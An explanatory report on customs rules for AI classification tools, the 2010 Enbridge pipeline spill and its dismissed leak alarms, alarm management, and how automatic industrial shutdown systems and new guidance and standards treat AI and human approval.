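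On January 16, 2026, CBP issued ruling HQ H350722 about an unnamed foreign company that had no broker's licence. The company's online platform connected importers with brokers, extracted data from shipping documents and used AI to suggest tariff codes based on details the importer entered, such as a product's name, material and use.

The first six digits of a product's tariff code are the same in most countries. An importer of centrifugal pumps might get the suggestion 8413.70. The United States adds two digits that determine the duty rate and two more for statistics, and an import declaration (an "entry") needs all ten digits.

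CBP held that the company could suggest codes of up to six digits, because these are general information not tied to a particular import. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, the company could not suggest eight- or ten-digit codes to customers who had engaged a broker through the platform, because it would then be directing both the customer and the broker on how to prepare the entry.

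| Platform's activity | CBP's position |
|---|---|
| Introducing importers to brokers | Allowed without a licence |
| Suggesting codes of up to six digits | Allowed without a licence |
| Suggesting eight- or ten-digit codes that feed an entry | Needs a broker's licence |
| Extracting entry data from shipping documents | Needs a broker's licence |
| Submitting an importer's identity form | Needs a broker's licence |
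| Handling an importer's power of attorney for a broker | Importer and broker must do this directly |

Lawyers disagree about how much room the ruling leaves for more detailed suggestions. In *Even AI Needs a License*, Diaz and Pirson (2026) treat anything beyond six digits as generally off limits to unlicensed companies. In *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, Finn (2026) writes that a tool might be permissible if it gives only general guidance, operates separately from any broker service and carries a meaningful disclaimer.

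A disclaimer alone is unlikely to be enough. In an earlier ruling, H290535, a seller gave customers ten-digit codes for its own merchandise and told them to verify the codes with an expert. The law firm GDLSK reports that CBP still considered this customs business. The most important factor seems to be whether the code will be used in an actual entry.

CBP was stricter about the document-reading tool, which used optical character recognition to find information in shipping documents and could fill in entry forms with it. CBP ruled that an unlicensed company "cannot decide what data should appear on an entry", whether it extracts the data by hand or automatically (quoted in Diaz and Pirson). The same would apply if the company bought the tool from another unlicensed company.

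CBP had reached the same conclusion in 2009 about a contractor that wanted to scan shipping documents for a service bureau. A licensed broker would have transmitted the entries, but CBP objected because the unlicensed contractor would already have determined the values and classifications in them, and the broker's approval would not have made up for that.

CBP's reasons concern licensing, but the experiment with pre-filled labels offers some support for this position. Like the clinical experts in that experiment, a broker who receives a completed form may correct its entries but fail to notice that something is missing.

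Diaz and Pirson conclude that AI "cannot replace U.S. brokers", which goes further than the ruling. CBP restricted what an unlicensed company may do for others, and the restriction would apply even if the company's tool never made a mistake. The ruling does not stop a licensed broker from using AI, or an importer from using its own software to classify its own goods. When an importer does this, the person who approves the AI's answer does not need a licence or have to pass an exam.

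### Brokers who use AI themselves

A broker must exercise "responsible supervision and control", which the regulations define as the supervision needed to ensure that it conducts its customs business properly. A licensed person does not have to examine every entry. Unlicensed employees may do the work under supervision, and a corporation can qualify for a licence with only one officer who is a broker.

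Unlike the definition of an empowered official, these regulations connect the number of qualified people to the amount of work. A brokerage must employ enough licensed brokers for the complexity of the work and the skills of its staff. When CBP evaluates supervision, it may consider the volume of business, staff training, whether licensed brokers are available for consultation and how often they audit employees' work. The regulations set no fixed ratio of brokers to entries.

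CBP may also consider the share of a broker's transactions that it rejects. That share can reveal careless work but is a poor measure of plausible mistakes. For example, if an AI tool picks a valid code for the wrong kind of pump, CBP may accept the entry and discover the error only in a later audit.

*AI in Customs Brokerage*, a blog post by TariffLens, which sells classification software, reports that CBP has applied the supervision standard to AI. The post quotes CBP as warning that a broker who is "relying solely on AI output for tariff classification" is probably not exercising responsible supervision and control, because the broker has not verified the code. TariffLens does not identify the document it quotes, and none of the three law firms' accounts of HQ H350722 mentions the warning. The warning is consistent with the regulations, but a broker should not treat it as part of the ruling.

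The quoted warning does not specify how a broker should verify a code. TariffLens recommends full automation for routine shipments when the AI is at least 95 percent confident, with periodic human audits. That is defensible if a broker has already classified the same product and the software only reuses that code. It would be risky for a new product, because ChatGPT-4o was highly confident even about research projects that an expert considered ambiguous. It would be a stronger check if the broker classified the product before looking at the AI's suggestion.

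*CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a rule that will give customs brokers more to check from January 5, 2027. Before filing for a client, a broker will have to examine records such as corporate charters and financial statements to confirm that the client qualifies as a US importer. One way to qualify is for US citizens or permanent residents to own at least 51 percent of the business. Brokers will have to keep the records for five years and stop filing for clients that do not qualify, unless CBP has validated those clients under its supply-chain security programme.

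CBP is also changing its penalty guidelines so that it can pursue brokers under a second statute as well as the licensing law, which caps fines at $30,000. Brokers will therefore have more to lose from a mistake. They will also have less time for each tariff code unless they hire more staff or automate more of the work.

### Export authorities have not addressed AI

BIS, the State Department and the European Commission do not appear to have published any statement in 2026 on using AI to classify exports or screen customers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but this is not guidance on export control.

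CBP's six-digit limit does not apply to exports either, because it depends on the customs broker's licence, and US export control rules require no similar licence for people who classify goods for others. A software vendor can therefore suggest a complete export classification, and an exporter can adopt it without a licensed person checking it. Because civil liability can be strict, the exporter may still have to pay if the classification is wrong.

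## The 2010 Enbridge pipeline spill and the leak alarms that were dismissed

On July 25, 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge's leak-detection software raised an alarm within five minutes and many more the next morning. Control room staff explained these alarms away and restarted the pumps twice. They learned of the rupture more than 17 hours after it happened, when an outsider phoned. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) interviewed the staff and reviewed transcripts of their calls. Its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), records who said what to whom, which OFAC's releases on dismissed sanctions alerts do not.

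### The alarm that stopped by itself

Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Enbridge ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta, where each controller operated several pipelines remotely. (All times here are Michigan time.)

At 5:55 p.m. on Sunday, the controller began a planned ten-hour shutdown by stopping the pumps at one station after another. At 5:58 the pipe split along a stretch of nearly seven feet that corrosion and cracks had weakened. The Marshall pump station, just upstream, shut down automatically, and three alarms appeared on the controller's screen almost at once. Within the same few seconds the controller stopped that station as planned, so the shutdown seemed to explain the loss of pressure.

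By 6:03 the controller had received at least eight more alarms, including the most serious kind the leak-detection software could produce. The controller told the shift lead, who consulted the analyst responsible for that software. At 6:05 the analyst phoned the controller and blamed column separation, a gap of vapour in the oil. The alarm stopped by itself within minutes, and nobody discussed it again that shift.

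The controller had 29 years' experience but was requalifying after six months away, under a mentor with 30 years' experience. Both told investigators that once the leak alarm stopped, they no longer worried about the low pressure at Marshall, which stayed at zero all night.

Leak alarms on this system always stopped after a shutdown, because the oil was no longer flowing. The head of the leak-detection group called this common knowledge, but it appeared in neither the controllers' procedures nor the analysts'. The controllers first dismissed a correct alarm, then made an error of omission by treating its disappearance as a sign that nothing was wrong.

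### How a vapour gap can look like a leak

In simplified form, the software calculated:

imbalance = oil pumped in − oil delivered − increase in oil stored in the pipe

Meters measure the first two quantities. A computer model of the pipeline calculates the third from the pipe's dimensions and the current pressure, temperature and density. If the pipe is intact and full of liquid, the imbalance should be close to zero. When the imbalance passed a threshold, the software raised a "5-minute", "20-minute" or "2-hour" alarm, with the shortest time indicating the largest leak.

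Column separation occurs when the pressure falls so low that some of the oil turns to vapour. When the pumps restart, incoming oil fills the space occupied by vapour before it pushes anything out at the far end, so more oil enters than leaves and the pressure downstream barely rises. A ruptured pipe produces the same readings. The model is also designed for a pipe that contains only liquid, so its results become unreliable when vapour is present.

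Staff could have distinguished a gap from a rupture. A gap has a limited volume, so pumping eventually fills it, whereas oil can keep escaping through a rupture indefinitely. Gaps also tend to form on high ground, and the land between Marshall and the next pump station never rises by more than about 100 feet.

A more basic problem was that a leak and column separation could occur together. Oil escaping through a rupture leaves a gap behind it, so the analysts may well have been right that the column had separated, but they still had to find out why.

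Past experience made column separation, the harmless explanation, seem likely. One analyst said it accounted for about three of every five calls in a typical shift, but that rate covered the whole network. On Line 6B, Enbridge had recorded only three such alarms, all since October 2009 and none near Marshall. Staff who checked that line's history would have had much less reason to dismiss the alarm.

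### Two restarts and a phone call

The night shift took over between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information but did not require a written record. One night shift lead later said nobody had mentioned the leak alarm, the shutdown or the coming restart. The new controller knew about the restart but not the alarms. The controller expected a slow start because the Niles pump station was out of use while an inspection tool was in the line.

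At 4:04 a.m. the controller started the pumps. A 5-minute leak alarm appeared at 4:12, and the night analyst, a former controller with 20 years' experience, attributed it to column separation. The analyst then noticed that nobody had set up the software to account for closed valves at Niles. This real fault gave staff another reason to distrust the alarms.

More alarms had arrived by 4:24, and the pressure beyond Marshall was still below 1 pound per square inch. The analyst and one shift lead told the controller to keep pumping. The other shift lead estimated that the gap would take about 20 minutes to fill. When the Sarnia terminal's operator remarked on the slow start, the controller replied that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking."

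By about 5:00 the estimated time had run out. Oil was entering the pipeline at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had reached Sarnia since the start. If the pumping rate had been steady, about four fifths of the oil was missing. Under Enbridge's procedure, staff were to treat any volume difference over 10 percent as a confirmed leak. The shift lead ordered a shutdown at 5:03 but did not declare a leak.

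At 6:35 the other shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor and brought in the analyst. The supervisor said they could treat the alarms as a leak, or treat them as column separation and try again. The analyst called the alarm "false" because the software was unreliable when the column had separated. This reasoning was close to circular, since the analysts relied on the same software to detect vapour in the line. The supervisor told the shift lead to try again.

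The Sarnia operator could hardly believe that they were restarting the line, and later told investigators about warning both shift leads and the analyst of a possible leak. The second attempt lasted from 7:20 to 7:52. The pressure beyond Marshall never exceeded 4 pounds per square inch, and more leak alarms appeared. The controller told Sarnia, "Something about this feels wrong," just before going home.

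The next controller looked back at Sunday's readings, saw the sudden drop in pressure at Marshall and told a shift lead. At 10:16 a.m. the other shift lead on duty asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, saying "We haven't had any phone calls," and agreed to a third restart.

Residents had been phoning the emergency services since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters searched for natural gas with a detector that would probably not have registered the oil unless they were very close to it. They found nothing, and dispatchers told later callers that a crew had already investigated. Enbridge did not hear about any of this. At 11:17 a.m. a gas and electricity company worker responding to the reported smells phoned Enbridge's control room to say that oil was getting into a creek. Staff began closing valves around the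 rupture within a minute.

The spill totalled about 843,000 gallons, and the NTSB calculated that the two restarts contributed 683,000 gallons, or 81 percent. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By July 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

### Many reviewers, one diagnosis

Controllers, shift leads, an analyst, a supervisor and a regional manager all considered the problem on Monday morning. Nearly all of their confidence came from the analyst's diagnosis, so having several people involved added little independent review.

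The analyst had no authority over the pipeline. Enbridge had created the job in 2008 within its information technology department to check whether the leak software was working correctly. Under their flowchart, analysts were supposed to report column separation, warn that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to the controller. But the control room's procedures led staff to expect a verdict of "valid" or "false", so each group could believe that the other had ruled out a leak.

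The controllers had the authority to stop a pipeline without fear of punishment. But the night controller had three and a half years' experience and assumed that the shift leads knew at least as much. Enbridge chose shift leads mainly for their leadership skills, and nobody regularly tested their technical knowledge. According to the NTSB, the supervisor also lacked the knowledge to question the analyst properly. The agency compares the supervisor to an airline captain in Detroit who had just returned from a long absence and let the first officer navigate on the ground. The first officer steered them onto an active runway, and another plane hit theirs.

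Adding another reviewer helps only if that person looks at the evidence independently. Skitka's student crews, watching the same screen, made as many errors as individuals. At Enbridge, most reviewers heard the analyst's explanation first and did not look at the screen themselves. The one reviewer who went back to the original pressure readings, the Monday morning controller, found the strongest evidence of a rupture within about an hour.

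Training had not prepared them for the alarm either. Controllers practised leaks every year on a simulator that did not reproduce the leak software's alarms. Controllers, analysts and supervisors also trained separately.

### What became of the ten-minute limit

Enbridge had a rule that should have made much of this discussion unnecessary. In March 1991, another of its pipelines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the same control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then told the regulator that controllers would shut down and isolate a line if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes.

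One controller told investigators that by 2010 staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. They could readily attribute a leak alarm to column separation, a gap in the oil inside the pipe. Filling the gap meant pumping more oil, which could take longer than ten minutes. In May 2010 Enbridge circulated a draft procedure that would start the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to fill a known gap. The shift lead used this draft during the first restart, although Enbridge had not approved it.

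Besides a shutdown, the approved procedure for suspected column separation required staff to close the valves and have someone in the field check for a leak if the column had not recovered within ten minutes. The on-call supervisor could allow a restart only if that person found no leak. The supervisor approved the second restart even though nobody had checked the line, so the approval was only a formality.

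At the rate the controller reported, ten minutes of pumping would have put about 66,000 gallons into the line, roughly a tenth of what the two restarts added. The ten-minute limit would not have prevented the rupture or the initial loss of oil, but it didn't require anyone to diagnose the problem correctly. It failed because the people it applied to could decide that the readings had been explained.

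The NTSB describes this as a "culture of deviance", in which each departure from the rules makes the next one easier. The phrase comes from research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In July 2012 the pipeline regulator accused Enbridge of 24 violations and proposed a penalty of nearly $3.7 million. Eleven of the alleged violations were failures to follow the control room's own procedures.

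### Milford Haven and limits on alarm rates

At Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, alarms came faster than two operators could read them. Staff faced "a barrage of alarms for five hours" before the explosion of July 24, 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also describes a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, and screens that gave no overview of the process. As at Enbridge, staff tried to keep equipment running when they should have shut it down.

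Engineers now call such a burst an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* gives typical targets for each operator, based on the British guide EEMUA 191, the US standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. The table shows typical action limits, which plants often set themselves.

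| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

An average of two alarms every ten minutes leaves the operator five minutes to notice each alarm, work out the cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. exida's *Evaluating Alarm System Performance in a Multi Operator Control Room* quotes ISA-18.2 as basing its limits on these steps. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, EEMUA 191 sets a stricter limit for normal operation, an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes.

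Many plants far exceed these limits. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that thousands of alarms a day are common in chemical plants. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

The Enbridge controller received at least 11 alarms in the five minutes after the rupture, just enough to meet the definition of an alarm flood. Every alarm in the control room also made the same sound, however urgent it was. But the flood was brief, and staff then had ten hours with the pipeline stopped to examine the readings. The analysts averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 calls a shift in 2010, a manageable workload. Limits on alarm rates address the problem at Milford Haven, where people had too little time to think, but do little for reviewers who have time but have learned to expect a harmless cause. A company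 also needs to track how often each kind of alarm turns out to be true, preferably for each pipeline separately.

### US rules for pipeline control rooms

The United States already had a control room rule when Line 6B ruptured, but companies did not yet have to follow it. A 2005 NTSB study of 13 pipeline accidents had found that controllers were slow to recognise the leak in ten of them. Congress ordered new regulations the following year. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) issued them in December 2009 as *Pipeline Safety* (2009), and the main requirements took effect between October 2011 and August 2012.

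According to PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), section 192.631 applies to gas pipelines, and a parallel section, 195.446, applies to pipelines carrying hazardous liquids such as oil. The table compares the current requirements for liquid pipelines, from eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, with what happened at Enbridge.

| What the company must do now | Enbridge in 2010 |
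|---|---|
| Define controllers' authority, and the role and qualifications of anyone who can overrule them | An analyst with no formal authority effectively settled the question |
| Record shift changes and specify what staff must pass on | A night shift lead did not hear about the leak alarm |
| Check every month for false alarms, disabled alarms and sensor values that staff have overridden for too long | The leak software had the wrong settings for the closed valves at Niles |
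| Allow enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and limit working hours | Controllers worked 12-hour shifts and alternated between days and nights |
| Train controllers with simulations, and together with the people they work with | The simulator lacked leak-software alarms, and staff trained separately |
| Keep records showing that any departure from these procedures was necessary for safety | Staff used a draft procedure to exceed the ten-minute limit |

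Companies must also check at least once a year that controllers have enough time to analyse and respond to alarms. The rule sets no maximum number of alarms, so the figures in the industry standards remain targets unless a company adopts them. It also leaves the limit on working hours to the company.

The requirement on records would probably have been the hardest for Enbridge to meet, because it is hard to see how anyone could have documented that pumping for nearly an hour, under a ten-minute limit, was necessary for safety. The requirement on authority covers people who can "direct or supersede" a controller's technical actions, so a company could argue that it excludes an analyst who only gives advice. Monthly checks would also have come too late for a valve that staff had closed the evening before.

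### What the Board asked for and what changed

In a letter to Enbridge, the NTSB (2012) reported 19 new recommendations, eight of them to PHMSA and six to Enbridge. Most concerned cracked pipes and spill response, but two of those to PHMSA were about control room staff.

The first was to require the kind of team training that airline crews receive. PHMSA amended its rule in January 2017, and companies had to comply by January 23, 2018, seven and a half years after the spill. The training must include anyone who would reasonably be expected to work with controllers during normal, abnormal or emergency operations, so it covers advisers like Enbridge's analysts.

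The second was to extend controllers' formal qualification tests to everyone involved in operating decisions. Section 195.446 requires companies to define the qualifications of people who can overrule a controller, but it does not itself require those people to pass the controllers' tests.

The NTSB also asked Enbridge to train its control room staff as teams twice a year and to make leak detection accurate during shutdowns, restarts and column separation. By the time the report came out, Enbridge had doubled the number of simulator sessions, installed more flow meters on Line 6B and introduced written procedures for shift changes. It had also added technical specialists to support the controllers and barred staff from overriding approved procedures. Canada's National Energy Board (2013) later inspected the Edmonton control room and issued an order to address the remaining problems.

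Team training may be less useful than the NTSB hoped. The night controller and the Sarnia operator both said that the line might be leaking, and their colleagues restarted it anyway. The ban on overriding procedures addresses this more directly, because the approved procedure required someone to inspect the line before anyone could authorise a restart.

Enbridge also told its analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid, without suggesting a cause or remedy. This keeps them from taking over the controller's decision, but "valid" was already ambiguous. An analyst who thinks a real imbalance has a harmless cause could still call the alarm invalid, and the controller would hear even less of the analyst's reasoning.

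## Industrial shutdown systems that act without human approval

Enbridge's ten-minute limit worked only if staff chose to apply it. Process plants often remove that choice for their worst hazards by using a safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down without human approval. People still approve the system's design, any bypass and the restart.

### Sensor, logic and valve

In the earlier tank example, the operator had to decide whether to trust the high-level switch or the ordinary gauge. A safety instrumented system would act without that decision. A sensor near the top of the tank sends its reading to a logic solver, a dedicated controller that compares the reading with a fixed limit. If the reading exceeds the limit, the logic solver cuts the power to a valve on the inlet pipe, and a spring pushes the valve shut. Engineers call this a trip. They usually design the circuit so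 that a cut cable or a power failure also closes the valve.

The valve closes even if the sensor is faulty. Stopping the inflow is safe either way, and staff can look for the cause afterwards.

The normal control system uses a gauge to keep the tank at the level the operators have chosen. If that gauge sticks at half full, the control system will keep filling the tank. If the trip, or automatic shutdown, relied on the same gauge, the faulty reading that caused the overfill would also keep the trip from activating. Engineers therefore give the safety system its own sensor, logic solver and, where the hazard warrants it, valve. Separation also makes it less likely that a change to the control software, or an intruder in it, will affect the trip.

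The main international standard for these systems in process plants is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sets requirements for specification, design, installation, operation and maintenance, so that a company can trust the system to reach or maintain a safe state (IEC, 2016). The company must identify each hazard, decide how much protection it needs and specify what each trip measures and when it acts. It also chooses a target failure rate, called a safety integrity level. At level 1, the lowest, a trip fails between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and at level 2 between 0.1 and 1 percent. Regular testing is essential because a valve stuck open may give no sign of it until the trip is next needed.

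IEC 61511 allows an operator to be part of a shutdown system. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains how much risk reduction a British plant can claim when an operator responds to an alarm. The company can normally claim no more than a tenfold reduction for the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together, which means assuming that they fail at least 10 percent of the times they are needed. To claim more, it must treat them together as a safety instrumented system. The guidance does not specify how reliable an operator is.

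### What an approval step does to the accident rate

Suppose a tank starts to overfill once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year, and an automatic trip fails 1 percent of the times it is needed. The expected number of accidents is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

The plant manager, tired of needless shutdowns, now requires an operator to approve each trip. Suppose the operator fails to approve a necessary trip 10 percent of the time, by misjudging the situation or answering too late. The inflow stops only if the operator approves the trip and the trip works, which happens on 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1 percent of demands. The combined failure rate is therefore 10.9 percent, and accidents rise to about 0.011 a year.

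If the trip stays automatic and the operator can also stop the inflow independently, an accident happens only when both fail. The rate falls to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0001 a year.

| Arrangement | Share of demands that end in an accident | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve the trip | 10.9% | 0.0109 | 92 years |
| Automatic trip alone | 1% | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
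| Automatic trip, with the operator as an independent safeguard | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

The same operator makes accidents eleven times as frequent in one position and a tenth as frequent in the other.

Requiring approval from a more reliable operator, one who failed only 1 percent of the time, would still roughly double the accident rate. A better trip would not help much either, because even a flawless one would fail on 10 percent of demands if it had to wait for the original operator. An approval step can reduce the number of needless shutdowns, but never the number of missed ones.

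### When the operator and the machine share a sensor

The figure of 0.0001 assumes that the operator and the trip fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that half of the trip's failures happen because its level sensor reads too low, and the operator relies on the same sensor. In those cases the operator sees a normal level and does nothing. The two safeguards then fail together on about 0.55 percent of demands, and accidents happen about 0.00055 times a year. The operator therefore cuts the accident rate by almost half rather than by nine tenths.

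A shared valve causes the same problem, since an operator's stop button is useless if it controls the valve that has stuck. Workload can also link the two failures, because a serious fault may set off so many alarms that the operator is least reliable just when the trip is needed.

AI can create a dependency that does not appear on the wiring diagram. Suppose an AI system reads the plant's sensors and tells the operator that the tank is filling normally. If the operator accepts the summary without checking it, the record lists both the AI and the operator, but only the AI has assessed the tank. At Enbridge, almost everyone else in the control room accepted a human analyst's judgment in the same way. The operator needs evidence that the AI system did not supply, such as a reading from a separate gauge or a report from a colleague who can look at the tank.

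In its letter *Follow up of artificial intelligence and safety*, Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, tells the companies it supervises that existing independence requirements for emergency shutdown, process safety, and fire and gas detection systems still apply if a company builds AI into them.

### Needless shutdowns

Unnecessary automatic shutdowns, known as trips, cost money and can be dangerous. A valve that closes suddenly can send a pressure surge through a pipe, and restarting a plant brings hazards that steady operation does not. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, which covers control equipment at major hazard sites, states that a site's safety report should address whether a safety instrumented system could itself start an accident.

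Suppose the automatic trip also acts needlessly once a year, and an operator would prevent nine out of ten of these shutdowns. Using the earlier figures, requiring operator approval then avoids 0.9 needless shutdowns a year but adds 0.0099 accidents. It reduces the total number of accidents only if more than about 1.1 percent of needless shutdowns cause an accident as bad as the one the trip prevents.

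By the same ratio, requiring approval saves money only if an accident costs less than about 91 needless shutdowns. If an accident cost as much as the $767 million Enbridge cleanup, each needless shutdown would have to cost more than $8.4 million for the approval step to save money.

Plants can often keep a single faulty sensor from causing an unnecessary shutdown or preventing a necessary one by fitting three sensors and shutting down automatically when any two detect danger. This works less well if the sensors can fail together, for instance because the same deposit blocks all three, so engineers may use different types.

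Some processes cannot be made safe simply by switching everything off. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after shutdown and needs cooling. In some chemical reactors, stopping the stirrer or the coolant can make the temperature rise uncontrollably. The automatic response then has to be a sequence, such as cutting the feed while keeping the coolant flowing. The case for human judgment is strongest when the right sequence depends on circumstances the designers could not foresee and there is enough time to think. Even then, it may be possible to automate a first step that gives the operator more time.

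### Where people do give approval

People make the most important decisions about a trip long before it happens. They choose the hazard, the limit and the response, and can check their work while no alarm is sounding. They also have to approve later changes. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018) reports that changes to an existing safety instrumented system must meet the standard too. Raising the trip point on the tank to stop nuisance trips changes every future shutdown decision, so it deserves more scrutiny than any single trip.

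Bypasses need the strictest approval during operation. Testing a sensor is difficult if each test shuts down the plant, so staff sometimes bypass the protection by disabling the trip or "forcing" an input, which makes the logic solver use a fixed value instead of the real reading. In a podcast on IEC 61511, the engineering consultancy Kenexis explains that a bypass must have a time limit and that the plant must compensate for the missing protection. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, lists rules including written procedures and a key lock or password on each bypass switch. Under its rules, an instrument used for a protective function in the normal control system can be out of service for at most 14 days.

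If staff bypass the example trip for 14 days a year without replacing its protection, the trip is unavailable 3.8 percent of the time, and the accident rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.0048 a year. If an operator watches a separate gauge during the bypass and stops the inflow on 90 percent of demands, the rate is about 0.0013. Nearly all of the added risk comes from failing to replace the protection, so the person who approves a bypass should ask who will watch the tank and with which instrument.

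That person should also be able to see every other bypass in force, because a forgotten bypass produces no alarm. Kenexis argues that authorisations should be kept in the software operators use, rather than in documents held by the instrument department.

After a trip, IEC 61511 generally requires the process to stay in its safe state until someone resets the system. Restarting may require a temporary bypass of the trip. For example, a low-flow trip would prevent a pump from ever starting, because there is no flow until the pump runs. A timer can end the bypass once the flow should have been established.

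Waiting for human approval does not increase the hazard when the decision is whether to restart a plant or allow an export, but it does when the decision is whether to trip the plant (shut it down). Enbridge had the right kind of rule for restarts, which required someone to inspect the line first, but nothing in the equipment enforced it. A reset switch beside the valve would at least require someone to go there.

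### The December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

On December 3, 2025, nine security and law enforcement agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work. The advice is voluntary, and none of the agencies is a process safety regulator.

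*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025) maps established and potential uses of AI onto the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
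| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | AI agents and language models that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and large language models usually at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI system has no permanent route into it.

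The entry for level 1 is the most surprising, because safety instrumented systems also maintain a safe state. Elsewhere, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require. The entry is compatible with this warning if a conventional trip backs up the model, but the table does not require one.

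The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because the models can invent plausible but false information.

The guidance covers both automation bias and the conditions that lead operators to wrongly dismiss alarms. Operators who depend on AI may make errors of omission and lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. False alarms distract them and can cause needless shutdowns, so the agencies advise companies to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones. They also recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, which helps operators stay independent of the system.

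The guidance's section on oversight begins by stating that "humans are responsible for functional safety", the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision. The guidance is mainly about machine learning, language models and AI agents, and does not propose an approval step for conventional automatic shutdowns, known as trips. A manager could still misread it as a reason to make someone approve every one.

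If an AI system proposes raising a reactor's temperature to increase output, an operator should have to approve the change, because the temperature stays where it is if nobody responds. The conventional system should shut the reactor down without waiting for human approval if the temperature passes the trip point. An AI system that predicts trouble before then can alert the operator, giving them a chance to act early while the automatic trip remains in place.

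The agencies recognise that people can intervene too late when AI directly controls equipment. They recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and other triggers for human intervention. Every process that uses AI should also be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch. Manual control works as a fallback only if operators still practise it, so the warning about lost skills concerns safety as well as training.

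### Standards for AI inside a safety function

Engineers who want to use AI in the shutdown function itself have had little guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, found that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly prohibited it.

Engineers write conventional safety software to a specification, and testers can check whether the program meets it. A machine-learning model gets much of its behaviour from data. It may be wrong about important cases missing from the data, and dangerous conditions are rare in the records of a well-run plant. If the model continues to learn in service, its behaviour moves away from what the testers examined.

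ISO/IEC distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. Conventional protection around an AI controller is the easiest to justify. The AI can freely adjust the flow into the tank, while the trip closes the valve at a fixed limit. The company doesn't have to prove that the AI is always right, but it does have to show that the trip can cope with whatever the AI might do. An erratic controller could place more demands on the trip. If overfills began once a year instead of once every ten years, the example trip would allow 0.01 accidents a year, almost as many as with the approval step.

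IEC is also revising IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based. The draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, uses three classes of software technology. Broadly, class I is AI that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards, class II is AI that needs extra methods, and class III is AI for which nobody has yet identified adequate methods. The new edition would apply to class I, and to class II only together with a new set of specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs the software but does not cover the software itself.

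Voting on the new edition closed on November 13, 2026, and the standard is still in development, according to IEC's listing (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The extra specifications may take longer, since the comment period on a committee draft of their third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed only in April 2026. IEC 61511 has not yet been updated. The set of standards IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment.

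The draft revision allows a person to be part of a safety system but does not cover in detail how to design for that person. A company that relies on an operator will still have to find evidence elsewhere that the operator can respond in time.

### What safety regulators accept

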